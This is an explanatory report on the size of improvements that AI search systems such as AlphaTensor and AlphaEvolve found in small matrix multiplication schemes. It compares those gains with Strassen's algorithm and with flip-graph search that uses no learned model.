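# How large are the improvements AI search has found in mature algorithmic problems?

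## What is a mature algorithmic problem, and how is a gain on one measured?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, such as sorting a list or multiplying two tables of numbers. Many common tasks are mature problems, meaning that experts have looked for better algorithms for decades and the best known solution had improved slowly or not at all before researchers began using machine learning. Since 2022, several AI systems, most of them from Google DeepMind, have improved on the best known solutions to mature problems, usually by small amounts. How much a small improvement matters depends on how one measures it and how much room for improvement was left.

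Two numbers enclose what is left. The best solution anyone has found gives an upper bound on the cost. If a method multiplies two 3×3 matrices (square tables with three rows and three columns) using 23 multiplications, then the smallest possible number is 23 or less. A lower bound is a proof that no solution can do better than a stated value. For 3×3 matrices Bläser (2013), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, a survey of the field, puts it at 19. The headroom is the distance between the best known solution and the best possible one, so here it lies somewhere between zero and four multiplications. For 2×2 matrices the best method uses seven multiplications and, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* recounts, the mathematician Shmuel Winograd proved that six cannot suffice. The headroom there is zero, and no search, however clever, will change that. (Where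 a bigger answer is better, the directions swap: the solution in hand sets the floor, and the impossibility proof sets the ceiling.)

A small gain on a mature problem may mean that there is room for more, because a new kind of search beat a record that experts had failed to improve for decades. But if a powerful search found an improvement of only a per cent or two, that could also mean that little is left to gain.

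In this report, AI search is a loop in which a program guided by a learned model proposes candidate solutions and an automatic test, the evaluator, scores them. The program keeps the good candidates and builds its next proposals on them. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, a system in which the loop is a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to a candidate method and subtracts one point from the score. The game ends in success when the chosen multiplications account for the whole matrix product, and finished games are used to train the neural network that picks the moves.

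Matrix multiplication suits this loop because the best method is hard to find, but a candidate is easy to check. No known formula yields the best method, and there are too many candidates to list. Alhussein Fawzi told Quanta Magazine that even for 3×3 matrices they outnumber the atoms in the universe. *Meta Flip Graph Meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) explains that a method is correct exactly when its coefficients satisfy a fixed list of equations, called the Brent equations. There is one equation for each choice of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the result, which makes 64 equations for 2×2 matrices and 4,096 for 4×4. A candidate that satisfies all of them is correct for every input, so nobody has to trust the program that proposed it.

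### Strassen's seven multiplications

The textbook way to multiply two matrices A and B is to pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching entries and add the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top left entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, and the other three entries have the same form, so the method takes eight multiplications and four additions. For n×n matrices, it takes n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions.

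Until 1969 there seemed to be nothing to add to this. Then Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, a paper of three pages, gave a method for 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. Harry Lewis, who edited a 2021 reprint of Strassen's paper, suggests that its author may have been trying to prove that the textbook count was the best possible. The seven products are:

- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
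- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Sums and differences of these give the four entries of the result:

- c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
- c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅
- c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄
- c₂₂ = p₁ + p₃ − p₂ + p₆

The top right entry is the quickest to check. It is p₃ + p₅, which expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is what the textbook method computes. The other entries work the same way, with more cancelling.

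A recipe of this kind is called a scheme. It forms a fixed number of products, each a sum of entries of A times a sum of entries of B, and then combines them into the result. A scheme's format is the dimensions of the matrices it multiplies, so a scheme for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix has the format 4×5×5. The rank of a format is the smallest number of multiplications that any scheme for it can use, so a scheme with R multiplications proves that the rank is at most R. An online catalogue of the best known schemes, which the computer scientist Alexandre Sedoglavic maintains, has 5,426 entries according to Perminov. Each entry gives an upper bound on the rank of its format.

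### From one small scheme to an exponent

Strassen's scheme isn't worth using on a single pair of 2×2 matrices, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions where the textbook method needs four. The gain comes from applying it to blocks. A 4,096×4,096 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose four entries are 2,048×2,048 matrices, and the seven formulas hold for blocks just as they do for numbers. Each of the seven block products then splits in the same way into seven smaller ones, down to single numbers.

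This works only because the scheme never swaps the order of a product, since ab generally doesn't equal ba when a and b are matrices. A scheme that will be applied to blocks must therefore keep everything from A on the left and everything from B on the right. Methods that ignore this rule can use fewer multiplications at a fixed size. Bläser describes one that multiplies a 2×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix with 10 multiplications, although the rank of that format is 11. It works when the entries are numbers, but it can't be applied recursively to blocks.

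Each time the matrices double in size, the textbook method needs eight times as many multiplications and Strassen's needs seven times as many. Starting from single numbers, ℓ doublings give matrices with n = 2^ℓ rows, which Strassen's method multiplies using 7^ℓ multiplications. Since ℓ = log₂ n, this count equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807, compared with n³ for the textbook method.

The additions do not change the exponent. Adding two blocks takes one step per entry, far fewer than multiplying them. Bläser shows that the full recursion uses 6(7^ℓ − 4^ℓ) additions and subtractions, so they grow at the same rate as the multiplications and bring the total to about seven times the number of multiplications. Strassen got the total below 4.7·n^2.807 by stopping the recursion at blocks of 17 to 32 rows and multiplying those blocks with the textbook method.

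The same reasoning turns any small scheme into a growth rate. An n×n scheme with R multiplications, applied recursively, has an implied exponent of log R / log n. Combining a rectangular k×m×n scheme that has R multiplications with its two rotated copies (n×k×m and m×n×k) gives a square scheme of size kmn with R³ multiplications, so the implied exponent is 3·log R / log(kmn).

All of these relate to one number, the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega). It is the infimum of the powers p for which two n×n matrices can be multiplied in about n^p operations as n grows, meaning that methods may get arbitrarily close to ω without any one of them reaching it. Bläser defines ω by counting only multiplications, then proves that counting every operation gives the same number. The exponent implied by any scheme is an upper bound on ω. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof, formalized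 in the proof checker Lean, that ω is exactly 9/4.

### Four ways to measure a gain

The simplest measure is the number of operations saved at one fixed size. Strassen's 2×2 scheme uses 7 multiplications instead of 8, saving 12.5%. The best known 3×3 scheme uses 23 instead of 27, saving 14.8%, which looks better on this measure.

The 3×3 scheme with 23 multiplications has an implied exponent of log 23 / log 3, or about 2.854, which is worse than Strassen's 2.807. A 3×3 scheme would need 21 multiplications or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent. Savings at a fixed size are much more common than improvements on that exponent. Perminov surveyed 680 formats with dimensions up to 16 and counted 52 schemes with an implied exponent below Strassen's. The weakness of exponents is that they describe only growth. The methods behind the lowest known upper bounds on ω beat Strassen's only for what Quanta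 Magazine calls absurdly large matrices.

Users notice an algorithm's actual running time, which depends on the machine as well as the method. The fastest scheme on a given chip may therefore not be the one with the fewest multiplications. For this reason, Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor in some experiments for speed on particular hardware as well as for correctness.

Some mature problems ask for a construction, an explicit mathematical object such as a large set of points with no three on a line, rather than a procedure that can be timed. The score is the object's size, so a gain is a larger object. A construction 3% larger than the record is an advance, but it does not by itself make any computation 3% faster, and one cannot average this gain with savings in multiplications.

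The clearest example of how far these measures can differ on a single result is the multiplication of 4×4 matrices. Two levels of Strassen's scheme take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found a scheme that takes 48 but uses complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) converts it into an equivalent scheme that uses ordinary fractions.

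At one level, the saving is one multiplication in 49, or 2.0%. The implied exponent falls from log 49 / log 4, about 2.807, to log 48 / log 4, about 2.792. The saving compounds under recursion because each level multiplies the count by 48 instead of 49. Six levels handle matrices with 4⁶ = 4,096 rows, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.884, a saving of 11.6%. The saving grows slowly with matrix size. Halving the number of multiplications would take 34 levels, and so matrices with about 3 × 10²⁰ rows.

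The counts so far leave out additions. Two levels of Strassen's scheme need 198 additions for a 4×4 product. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) give a formula for operation counts that implies 230 additions and shifts for their 2025 scheme (a shift is a fast multiplication or division by a power of two). Their scheme therefore uses one fewer multiplication but 32 more of these faster operations. The table applies each method recursively down to single numbers and gives counts with and without additions and shifts.

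| Method | Multiplications, 4×4 | Implied exponent | Multiplications, 4,096×4,096 | All operations, 4,096×4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | 3 | 68.7 billion | 137.4 billion |
| Strassen, two levels per step | 49 | 2.807 | 13.8 billion | 96.8 billion |
| 48-multiplication scheme | 48 | 2.792 | 12.2 billion | 100.0 billion |

When additions are counted too, the 11.6% saving becomes a loss of about 3%. The 48-multiplication scheme uses fewer operations in total only from eight levels of recursion on, at 65,536×65,536. It needs even more levels to beat a version of Strassen's scheme that uses 15 additions per step instead of the original 18. These totals do not predict operation counts in real programs, which stop the recursion early, as Strassen did, and so do fewer additions with either scheme.

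Even the full count of operations omits memory traffic, the fetching and storing of numbers, which can take a processor longer than the arithmetic. It omits rounding error too. Dumas and colleagues also built a variant of the 48-multiplication scheme that is more accurate in practice. It uses the same number of multiplications but needs 284 additions and shifts instead of 230.

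## How many multiplications have AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve saved in small matrix products?

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve have lowered the multiplication counts for dozens of small matrix formats. The direct gains described below range from one to four multiplications per format, or from 1.3% to 5%. The gain was larger for a less familiar problem, the product of a skew-symmetric matrix and a vector, where AlphaTensor's results led to a method with about half the multiplications.

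### A scheme as a sum of simple terms

Both systems search for schemes using a tensor, which here means a block of numbers with three axes. The tensor for multiplying 2×2 matrices A and B to get C has 4×4×4 = 64 cells, with one axis for the four entries of each matrix. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is a term in the sum for its C entry, and 0 otherwise. For example, c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, so the cells (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂) and (a₁₂, b₂₂, c₁₂) both hold 1. In total, eight cells hold 1, one for each multiplication in the textbook method.

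Every multiplication in a scheme also corresponds to a block of this shape. Three lists of coefficients describe the block. The list u gives the sum of A entries, v gives the sum of B entries, and w gives the entries of C that receive their product. The number in each cell is the matching coefficients from u, v and w multiplied together. Mathematicians call such a block a rank-one tensor.

Strassen's third product, a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), goes into c₁₂ and c₂₂, so its block has four non-zero cells. One, a 1 at (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂), is correct. The other three are errors that other products have to cancel. The fifth product, (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, cancels the −1 at (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂) and adds the missing 1 at (a₁₂, b₂₂, c₁₂), but it also adds new errors in c₁₁. When all seven blocks are added, every error cancels and the eight correct 1s remain.

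A scheme with R multiplications is therefore a way of writing the tensor as a sum of R rank-one terms, and each of the 64 cells gives one Brent equation that the scheme must satisfy. Finding the smallest possible R is NP-hard for tensors with three axes, and nobody knows an efficient general method, although the same problem is easy for an ordinary matrix.

### How AlphaTensor plays

AlphaTensor's game starts from the full tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists of coefficients, the program subtracts the corresponding rank-one term, and the player loses one point. The player has found a correct scheme when every entry in the tensor is zero. If that doesn't happen within a set number of moves, the game ends and the player loses more points, based on an estimate of how many more terms the remaining tensor would need. The player therefore never gains by using up the moves.

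The game is hard to search because it has so many possible moves. For 4×4 matrices, each of the three lists has 16 coefficients, so even when every coefficient is 0 or 1 there are 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess and Go. Fawzi and colleagues therefore used a neural network to propose a small sample of moves. The network takes the current tensor as input and outputs a probability distribution, from which the program draws candidate moves, and a prediction of the points still to be lost.

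Before each move, a tree search simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good predicted outcomes, or that it has rarely tried. The program then chooses a move, favouring those the search visited most. After the game, the network is trained to predict both the search's move preferences and the final score. Better predictions make the next search more effective. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go, used the same method.

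Breaking a tensor into few terms is hard, but adding random terms together to make one is trivial, so Fawzi and colleagues generated five million tensors with known decompositions and trained the network on those as well. Training on both random tensors and real games worked much better than training on either alone. They also rewrote the target tensor in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. A solution in any of them converts back into an ordinary scheme with the same number of multiplications, so AlphaTensor needed to succeed in only one.

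A single network learned all formats with dimensions up to 5. Training used 64 cores of Google's TPU chips, while 1,600 actors (copies of the program that play games) running on other TPUs supplied data. A run took about a week to converge, and the published results come from several runs.

### What AlphaTensor saved

The best-known result is a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, 4.1% fewer than the 49 used by two levels of Strassen's scheme. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Unwanted terms that appear an even number of times therefore cancel. With ordinary numbers they would add up, so the scheme fails. Applied recursively to n×n matrices modulo 2, it uses about n^2.778 multiplications.

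AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, though it found more than 14,000 schemes with that count, none of which can be turned into another by a symmetry. Its largest reported reduction in ordinary arithmetic was for the 4×5×5 format, from 80 multiplications to 76, or 5.0%, compared with 100 for the textbook method. This lowered the format's implied exponent from 2.855 to 2.821, which is still above Strassen's 2.807.

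Small schemes can also be combined into larger ones. By cutting bigger matrices into blocks and choosing a good scheme for each part, Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 formats with dimensions up to 12. These improvements are not all independent, because one better small scheme can lower the number of multiplications in every larger format that uses it.

AlphaTensor also equalled some old records. For 3×3 matrices, it found schemes with 23 multiplications, the same number Julian Laderman reached in 1976.

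### A problem where half the multiplications were unnecessary

In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, so the diagonal is zero. Before AlphaTensor, the known methods for multiplying an n×n skew-symmetric matrix by a vector used about n² multiplications. AlphaTensor found schemes for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Fawzi and colleagues saw a pattern in them, extended it to every n and proved that it works. The general method uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, or about half of n².

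The saving comes from an identity that can be checked by hand. The method computes one product, wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ), for each pair i < j. Swapping i and j changes the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same and can be used in both rows i and j. Row i of the answer is the sum of all the w products that involve i, plus a row term, which is bᵢ times the sum of the entries in row i of the matrix. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n rows each need one multiplication, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. The last row term can be found by subtraction instead, because the n row terms add up to minus the sum of all the w products, and this saves one more multiplication. For n = 1,000, the method takes 500,499 multiplications instead of about a million.

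The new method leaves little room for improvement. It uses at most n − 1 more multiplications than the lower bound of n(n − 1)/2, which is the number of independent entries in a skew-symmetric matrix. With fewer multiplications than that, every sum of matrix entries in the scheme would be zero for some non-zero matrix, and the scheme would wrongly return zero for every vector. At n = 1,000 the gap is at most 0.2%, which is why Fawzi and colleagues can call the method asymptotically optimal.

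This gain was about 50%, compared with 5% or less for ordinary matrix products, plausibly in part because the skew-symmetric problem had received less attention. Fawzi and colleagues cite one earlier source for it, whereas for ordinary matrix products they cite decades of searches by hand, by numerical optimization and by combinatorial programs. The identity is also simple enough that a determined search by hand would probably have found it.

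Neglect can explain why a gain went unfound, but the gain existed because the structure of the problem made half of the multiplications unnecessary. For cyclic convolution, an operation used in signal processing, AlphaTensor rediscovered the discrete Fourier transform, which already uses the fewest possible multiplications, so there were none left to save. Three problems are too few to separate the effect of attention from that of the room left for improvement.

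Halving the number of multiplications also matters less in practice than it may seem. By a direct count, the new method needs about 2.5n² additions and subtractions, for a total of about 3n² operations, compared with 2n² for the textbook method. It saves time only when a multiplication takes much longer than an addition, as when the entries are themselves large matrices. This may be one reason few people had looked for such a method.

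### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve searches over computer programs, using general-purpose language models in place of AlphaTensor's specialized network. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, describe the loop. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

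1. It draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database.
2. It builds a prompt from them, with their scores, instructions and any background that the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually as a block of code to find and a block to replace it with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program through the evaluator.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, from which later prompts draw.

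*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer and better ones. The evaluator gives wrong suggestions from either model a low score, so they do no lasting harm.

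For matrix products, each program in the database searched for schemes. The starting program used gradient descent, a standard optimization method. It fixed the number of terms R, filled the lists of coefficients with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to shrink the difference between the sum of the terms and the target tensor. The evaluator ran each program on several formats from many random starts, and recorded the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and how often it did so.

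Gradient descent produces decimals that are only approximately right. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number so that the scheme could be checked exactly. Many of AlphaEvolve's edits helped with this rounding. In the example Novikov and colleagues print, the edits add a penalty that pulls coefficients towards whole and half numbers, random noise that helps the search escape dead ends, and a limit on large values that tightens and loosens in cycles. AlphaEvolve reached that version after 15 successive edits.

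The researchers also shaped the search. In the printed example, the starting program already used complex coefficients. The researchers used the prompt to ask for solutions close to whole numbers. For some formats, though not 4×4, they also put their own ideas into the starting program. When they switched off parts of AlphaEvolve, such as the reuse of earlier programs or the background in the prompts, the results on matrix products got worse.

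The resources AlphaEvolve used are harder to judge than AlphaTensor's. Novikov and colleagues write that thousands of language model samples suffice and that evaluating one program can take on the order of 100 hours of computing. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, complained in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that they had not published the total computing time, the number of attempts or the human effort involved.

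### Fourteen formats, with an average saving of 2.5%

The white paper reports improvements in 14 formats. The table lists them from largest to smallest saving, with the exponent each new scheme implies.

| Format | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Saved | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 | 4.5% | 2.805 |
| 3×4×6 | 56 | 54 | 3.6% | 2.798 |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 | 3.2% | 2.820 |
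| 2×4×5 | 33 | 32 | 3.0% | 2.819 |
| 3×5×6 | 70 | 68 | 2.9% | 2.813 |
| 3×5×7 | 82 | 80 | 2.4% | 2.825 |
| 4×4×7 | 87 | 85 | 2.3% | 2.825 |
| 2×4×7 | 46 | 45 | 2.2% | 2.837 |
| 2×5×6 | 48 | 47 | 2.1% | 2.821 |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 | 2.0% | 2.792 |
| 4×4×8 | 98 | 96 | 2.0% | 2.822 |
| 2×4×8 | 52 | 51 | 1.9% | 2.836 |
| 4×4×5 | 62 | 61 | 1.6% | 2.814 |
| 3×4×8 | 75 | 74 | 1.3% | 2.829 |

Half of the improvements save a single multiplication, and none saves more than three. At least one follows from another. A 4×4×8 product is two 4×4×4 products side by side, so reducing the 4×4×4 count from 49 to 48 also reduces the 4×4×8 count from 98 to 96.

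Only three of the new schemes (4×4×4, 3×4×6 and 3×4×7) imply an exponent below Strassen's 2.807. None of them set a record, because A. V. Smirnov's 3×3×6 scheme, with 40 multiplications, already implied an exponent of 2.774.

The old records also differed greatly in age. John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr set the 2×4×5 record of 33 multiplications in 1971, so it had stood almost as long as Strassen's. The 4×4×5 record of 62 dated only from 2023 and came from flip graphs, a method that doesn't use a learned model.

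AlphaEvolve matched the records of 23 multiplications for 3×3×3 and 93 for 5×5×5. Novikov and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best known count for every format with dimensions up to 5. This does not extend to arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices still beats AlphaEvolve's 48.

### What was new about 48

The 4×4 result drew the most attention. Novikov and colleagues present it as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years, and AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices, but both claims need qualifying.

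Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for matrices whose entries are plain numbers. One, due to Winograd, uses the identity a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂. The identity replaces two multiplications with three, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₁b₂ only on a column of B, so the program can compute each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices that makes 32 multiplications for the 16 entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, or 48 in total. But the identity swaps the order of a product (b₂a₂ becomes a₂b₂), so it fails when the entries are matrix blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such methods exist and cannot be applied recursively, whereas AlphaEvolve's scheme can be.

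Going by publication dates, credit for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications belongs to Igor Kaporin, whose article appeared in November 2024, six months before the white paper. Kaporin searched for complex solutions of the Brent equations using nonlinear least squares, a numerical method with no learned model. Dumas and colleagues note that Kaporin had already announced a similar result. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) treats Kaporin's 48-multiplication scheme as established and analyses it alongside AlphaEvolve's. The white paper's references do not include Kaporin's article, and Epoch AI's open-problem entry, *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme.

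The two schemes nevertheless differ in a way that matters in practice. Davis pointed out in June 2025 that a scheme with complex coefficients can be inefficient for real matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the scheme could need anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications. Davis doubted that the result had practical value or much theoretical interest. Later that month, Dumas and colleagues published a version of AlphaEvolve's scheme that uses ordinary fractions, which removed the objection about complex coefficients.

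Their conversion uses a change of coordinates. It replaces A with XAY⁻¹ and B with YBZ⁻¹, where X, Y and Z are constant invertible matrices. The product is then XABZ⁻¹, and multiplying by X⁻¹ on the left and Z on the right recovers AB. Because X, Y and Z are constants, this changes a scheme's coefficients but not its number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues show that such a change can put complex numbers into Strassen's scheme, which doesn't need them. They asked whether the complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's scheme were also unnecessary, and used the scheme's symmetries to find a change of coordinates that removes them. They did the same for the 3×4×7 scheme with 63 multiplications.

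Moran and colleagues turned this into a systematic test. For each term of a scheme, they multiply its three coefficient matrices together. They look for a single matrix that converts every product into its complex conjugate (the same matrix with the sign of each imaginary part reversed). If no suitable matrix exists, the scheme has no equivalent with real coefficients. If one does exist, they can use it to construct the change of coordinates. AlphaEvolve's scheme passes the test and Kaporin's fails, so the two cannot be equivalent. AlphaEvolve was second to reach 48 multiplications, but it was its scheme that led to a version for real matrices.

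Moran and colleagues also proved that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no equivalent with whole-number coefficients. The versions without complex numbers need halves, which is why they fail in arithmetic modulo 2. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor used only whole numbers, typically from −2 to 2, and its changes of coordinates kept them whole, so it could not have found AlphaEvolve's scheme or any equivalent. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that a fixed set of coefficients might exclude efficient algorithms. The 14,000 schemes that AlphaTensor found with 49 multiplications were therefore weak evidence that 49 was close to the minimum.

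Later work has reduced the number of additions and shifts in the 48-multiplication scheme. Sedoglavic's catalogue, in the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, now lists a 2026 version whose operation count grows as 7⅜·n^2.792. That corresponds to 204 additions and shifts per 4×4 step, down from 230 in the 2025 version. With recursion down to single numbers, the new version uses fewer operations than Strassen's original scheme from 64×64 on. At 4,096×4,096 it takes about 90.1 billion, 6.9% fewer than Strassen's original, while the 2025 version took 3% more. But the variant of Strassen's scheme with 15 additions per step needs only about 83.0 billion operations at 4,096×4,096, and the new version doesn't use fewer than that variant until the matrices have about four million rows.

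Nobody has yet found a scheme with 47 multiplications for complex 4×4 matrices. Epoch AI lists this as an unsolved problem and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum.

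## Does search without learned models find gains of the same size?

Search without learned models finds gains of the same size for small matrix products. Programs that make random changes to a correct scheme, with no neural network to guide them, have matched or beaten AlphaTensor's multiplication count for every format with dimensions up to 5, and later versions need far less computing. There is less evidence on language models, and most of it concerns the narrower question of whether an elaborate loop like AlphaEvolve's finds more than asking the same model many times.

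### Random walks between correct schemes

AlphaTensor has a correct scheme only at the end of a successful game. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) introduced a search that starts from a correct scheme, such as the textbook one, and changes it in small steps that keep it correct. The flip graph is the network of all schemes for a format, linked by these steps.

Write each multiplication as u⊗v⊗w, where u, v and w are its coefficient lists for A, B and C. A flip applies to two multiplications that share a factor:

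u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

On the right, u⊗v′⊗w appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the total stays the same. The same move works when the shared factor is v or w.

A flip doesn't save anything by itself, but it can produce two multiplications that agree in two factors. A reduction merges such a pair into one:

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v⊗w′ = u⊗v⊗(w + w′)

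For a small example, suppose that part of a computation is c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂(b₁ + b₂) and c₂ = a₁b₂. It uses three multiplications, and no two of them agree in two factors, so no reduction is possible yet. But a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ share a₁. A flip replaces a₁b₁ with a₁(b₁ + b₂), which puts an unwanted a₁b₂ into c₁, and removes the excess by subtracting the a₁b₂ that c₂ needs anyway:

c₁ = a₁(b₁ + b₂) − a₁b₂ + a₂(b₁ + b₂)

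The first and last products now have the same B factor and the same destination, so a reduction merges them into (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂). Two multiplications remain, with c₁ = (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) − a₁b₂ and c₂ = a₁b₂.

Kauers and Moosbauer found that, modulo 2, only eight steps lead from the textbook method to Strassen's scheme. The connected part of the graph that contains both has only 272 schemes, counting schemes related by a symmetry as one. Larger formats have far too many schemes to list, and reductions are rare, so the program chooses its steps at random. Each step changes only two multiplications, so the program can take 100 million steps in minutes.

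A walk can get stuck among schemes from which flips never lead to a reduction. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, added a "plus" move that escapes by making the scheme temporarily worse. It takes two multiplications with no common factor, u⊗v⊗w and u′⊗v′⊗w′, and splits the second:

u′⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗v′⊗w′ + (u′ − u)⊗v′⊗w′

The scheme now has one more multiplication, but the new piece u⊗v′⊗w′ shares u with u⊗v⊗w, and the move finishes by flipping those two. Later reductions may remove more multiplications than the move added. In tests on 4×4 matrices, walks with and without plus moves did equally well for about a million steps. After that, the walks without plus moves slowed down while the others kept improving.

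Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, searched for ways to multiply matrices with special structure. Their program made a plus move only after 50,000 steps without progress, and ended each walk after at most a million steps. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, proved that, modulo 2, flips and plus moves can turn any scheme for a square format into any other for the same format. A path to the best scheme therefore exists in that setting, but it may be too long for a random walk to find.

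### AlphaTensor's counts at a fraction of the cost

The table compares AlphaTensor with two generations of flip graph search. All three work modulo 2, and both flip graph searches start from the textbook method.

| Format | Textbook | AlphaTensor | Flip graph, 2022 | With plus moves, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 | 64 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4×5 | 80 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| 4×5×5 | 100 | 76 | 76 | 73 |
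| 5×5×5 | 125 | 96 | 97 | 94 |

The 2023 counts are 2% to 5% below AlphaTensor's in the last three rows, so these gains are about as large as AlphaTensor's own.

AlphaTensor helped with one of the early records. Kauers and Moosbauer got only to 97 multiplications for 5×5 matrices when they started from the textbook method, but they reached 95 within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme. Arai and colleagues later reached 94 without using AlphaTensor's scheme. They used plus moves and also confined the walk at first to a small corner of the matrices, then gradually opened up the rest. Without this restriction, 100 million steps from the textbook 5×5 method did not save any multiplications. Their experiments ran on one thread of a laptop processor, far less hardware than AlphaTensor's training needed.

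In ordinary arithmetic, the gains were smaller. A program can sometimes "lift" a scheme from arithmetic modulo 2 by extending it to work modulo 4, 8, 16 and so on, until it can recover coefficients that are whole numbers or fractions. Kauers and Moosbauer lifted schemes with 62 multiplications for 4×4×5 and 97 for 5×5×5, each using one fewer multiplication than the previous record. But none of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices could be lifted, even to arithmetic modulo 4.

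By September 2026, a search could find a scheme with 47 multiplications modulo 2 in seconds or minutes. Medley and colleagues ran the search on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics chip, at over a billion steps per second. Ten runs starting from the textbook 4×4 method averaged 40 seconds with a shortcut that detects some reductions early, and 78 seconds without it. The slowest took 130 seconds. In another test, runs with the best setting averaged 2.6 seconds.

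An AlphaTensor training run took about a week, roughly 15,000 times as long as 40 seconds, and used many more chips. The comparison is not quite fair to AlphaTensor, because its network learned many formats at once on older hardware, and because Medley and colleagues knew that 47 was possible and could tune their program to reach it. These differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The same program lowered the record for multiplying 7×7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245, a saving of 1.2%. How much computation this took is unknown, because the search ran unattended and Medley and colleagues did not record its timing or exact settings.

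### 207 new records on two personal computers

Flip graph search has also produced many records in ordinary arithmetic. In March, *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) improved the records for 79 formats, including 4×4×10, where the new scheme uses 115 multiplications and has an implied exponent of 2.805. In June, Perminov improved on the March records in 207 of the 680 formats surveyed. The searches ran on a laptop and a desktop computer, and individual runs took from several days to two weeks.

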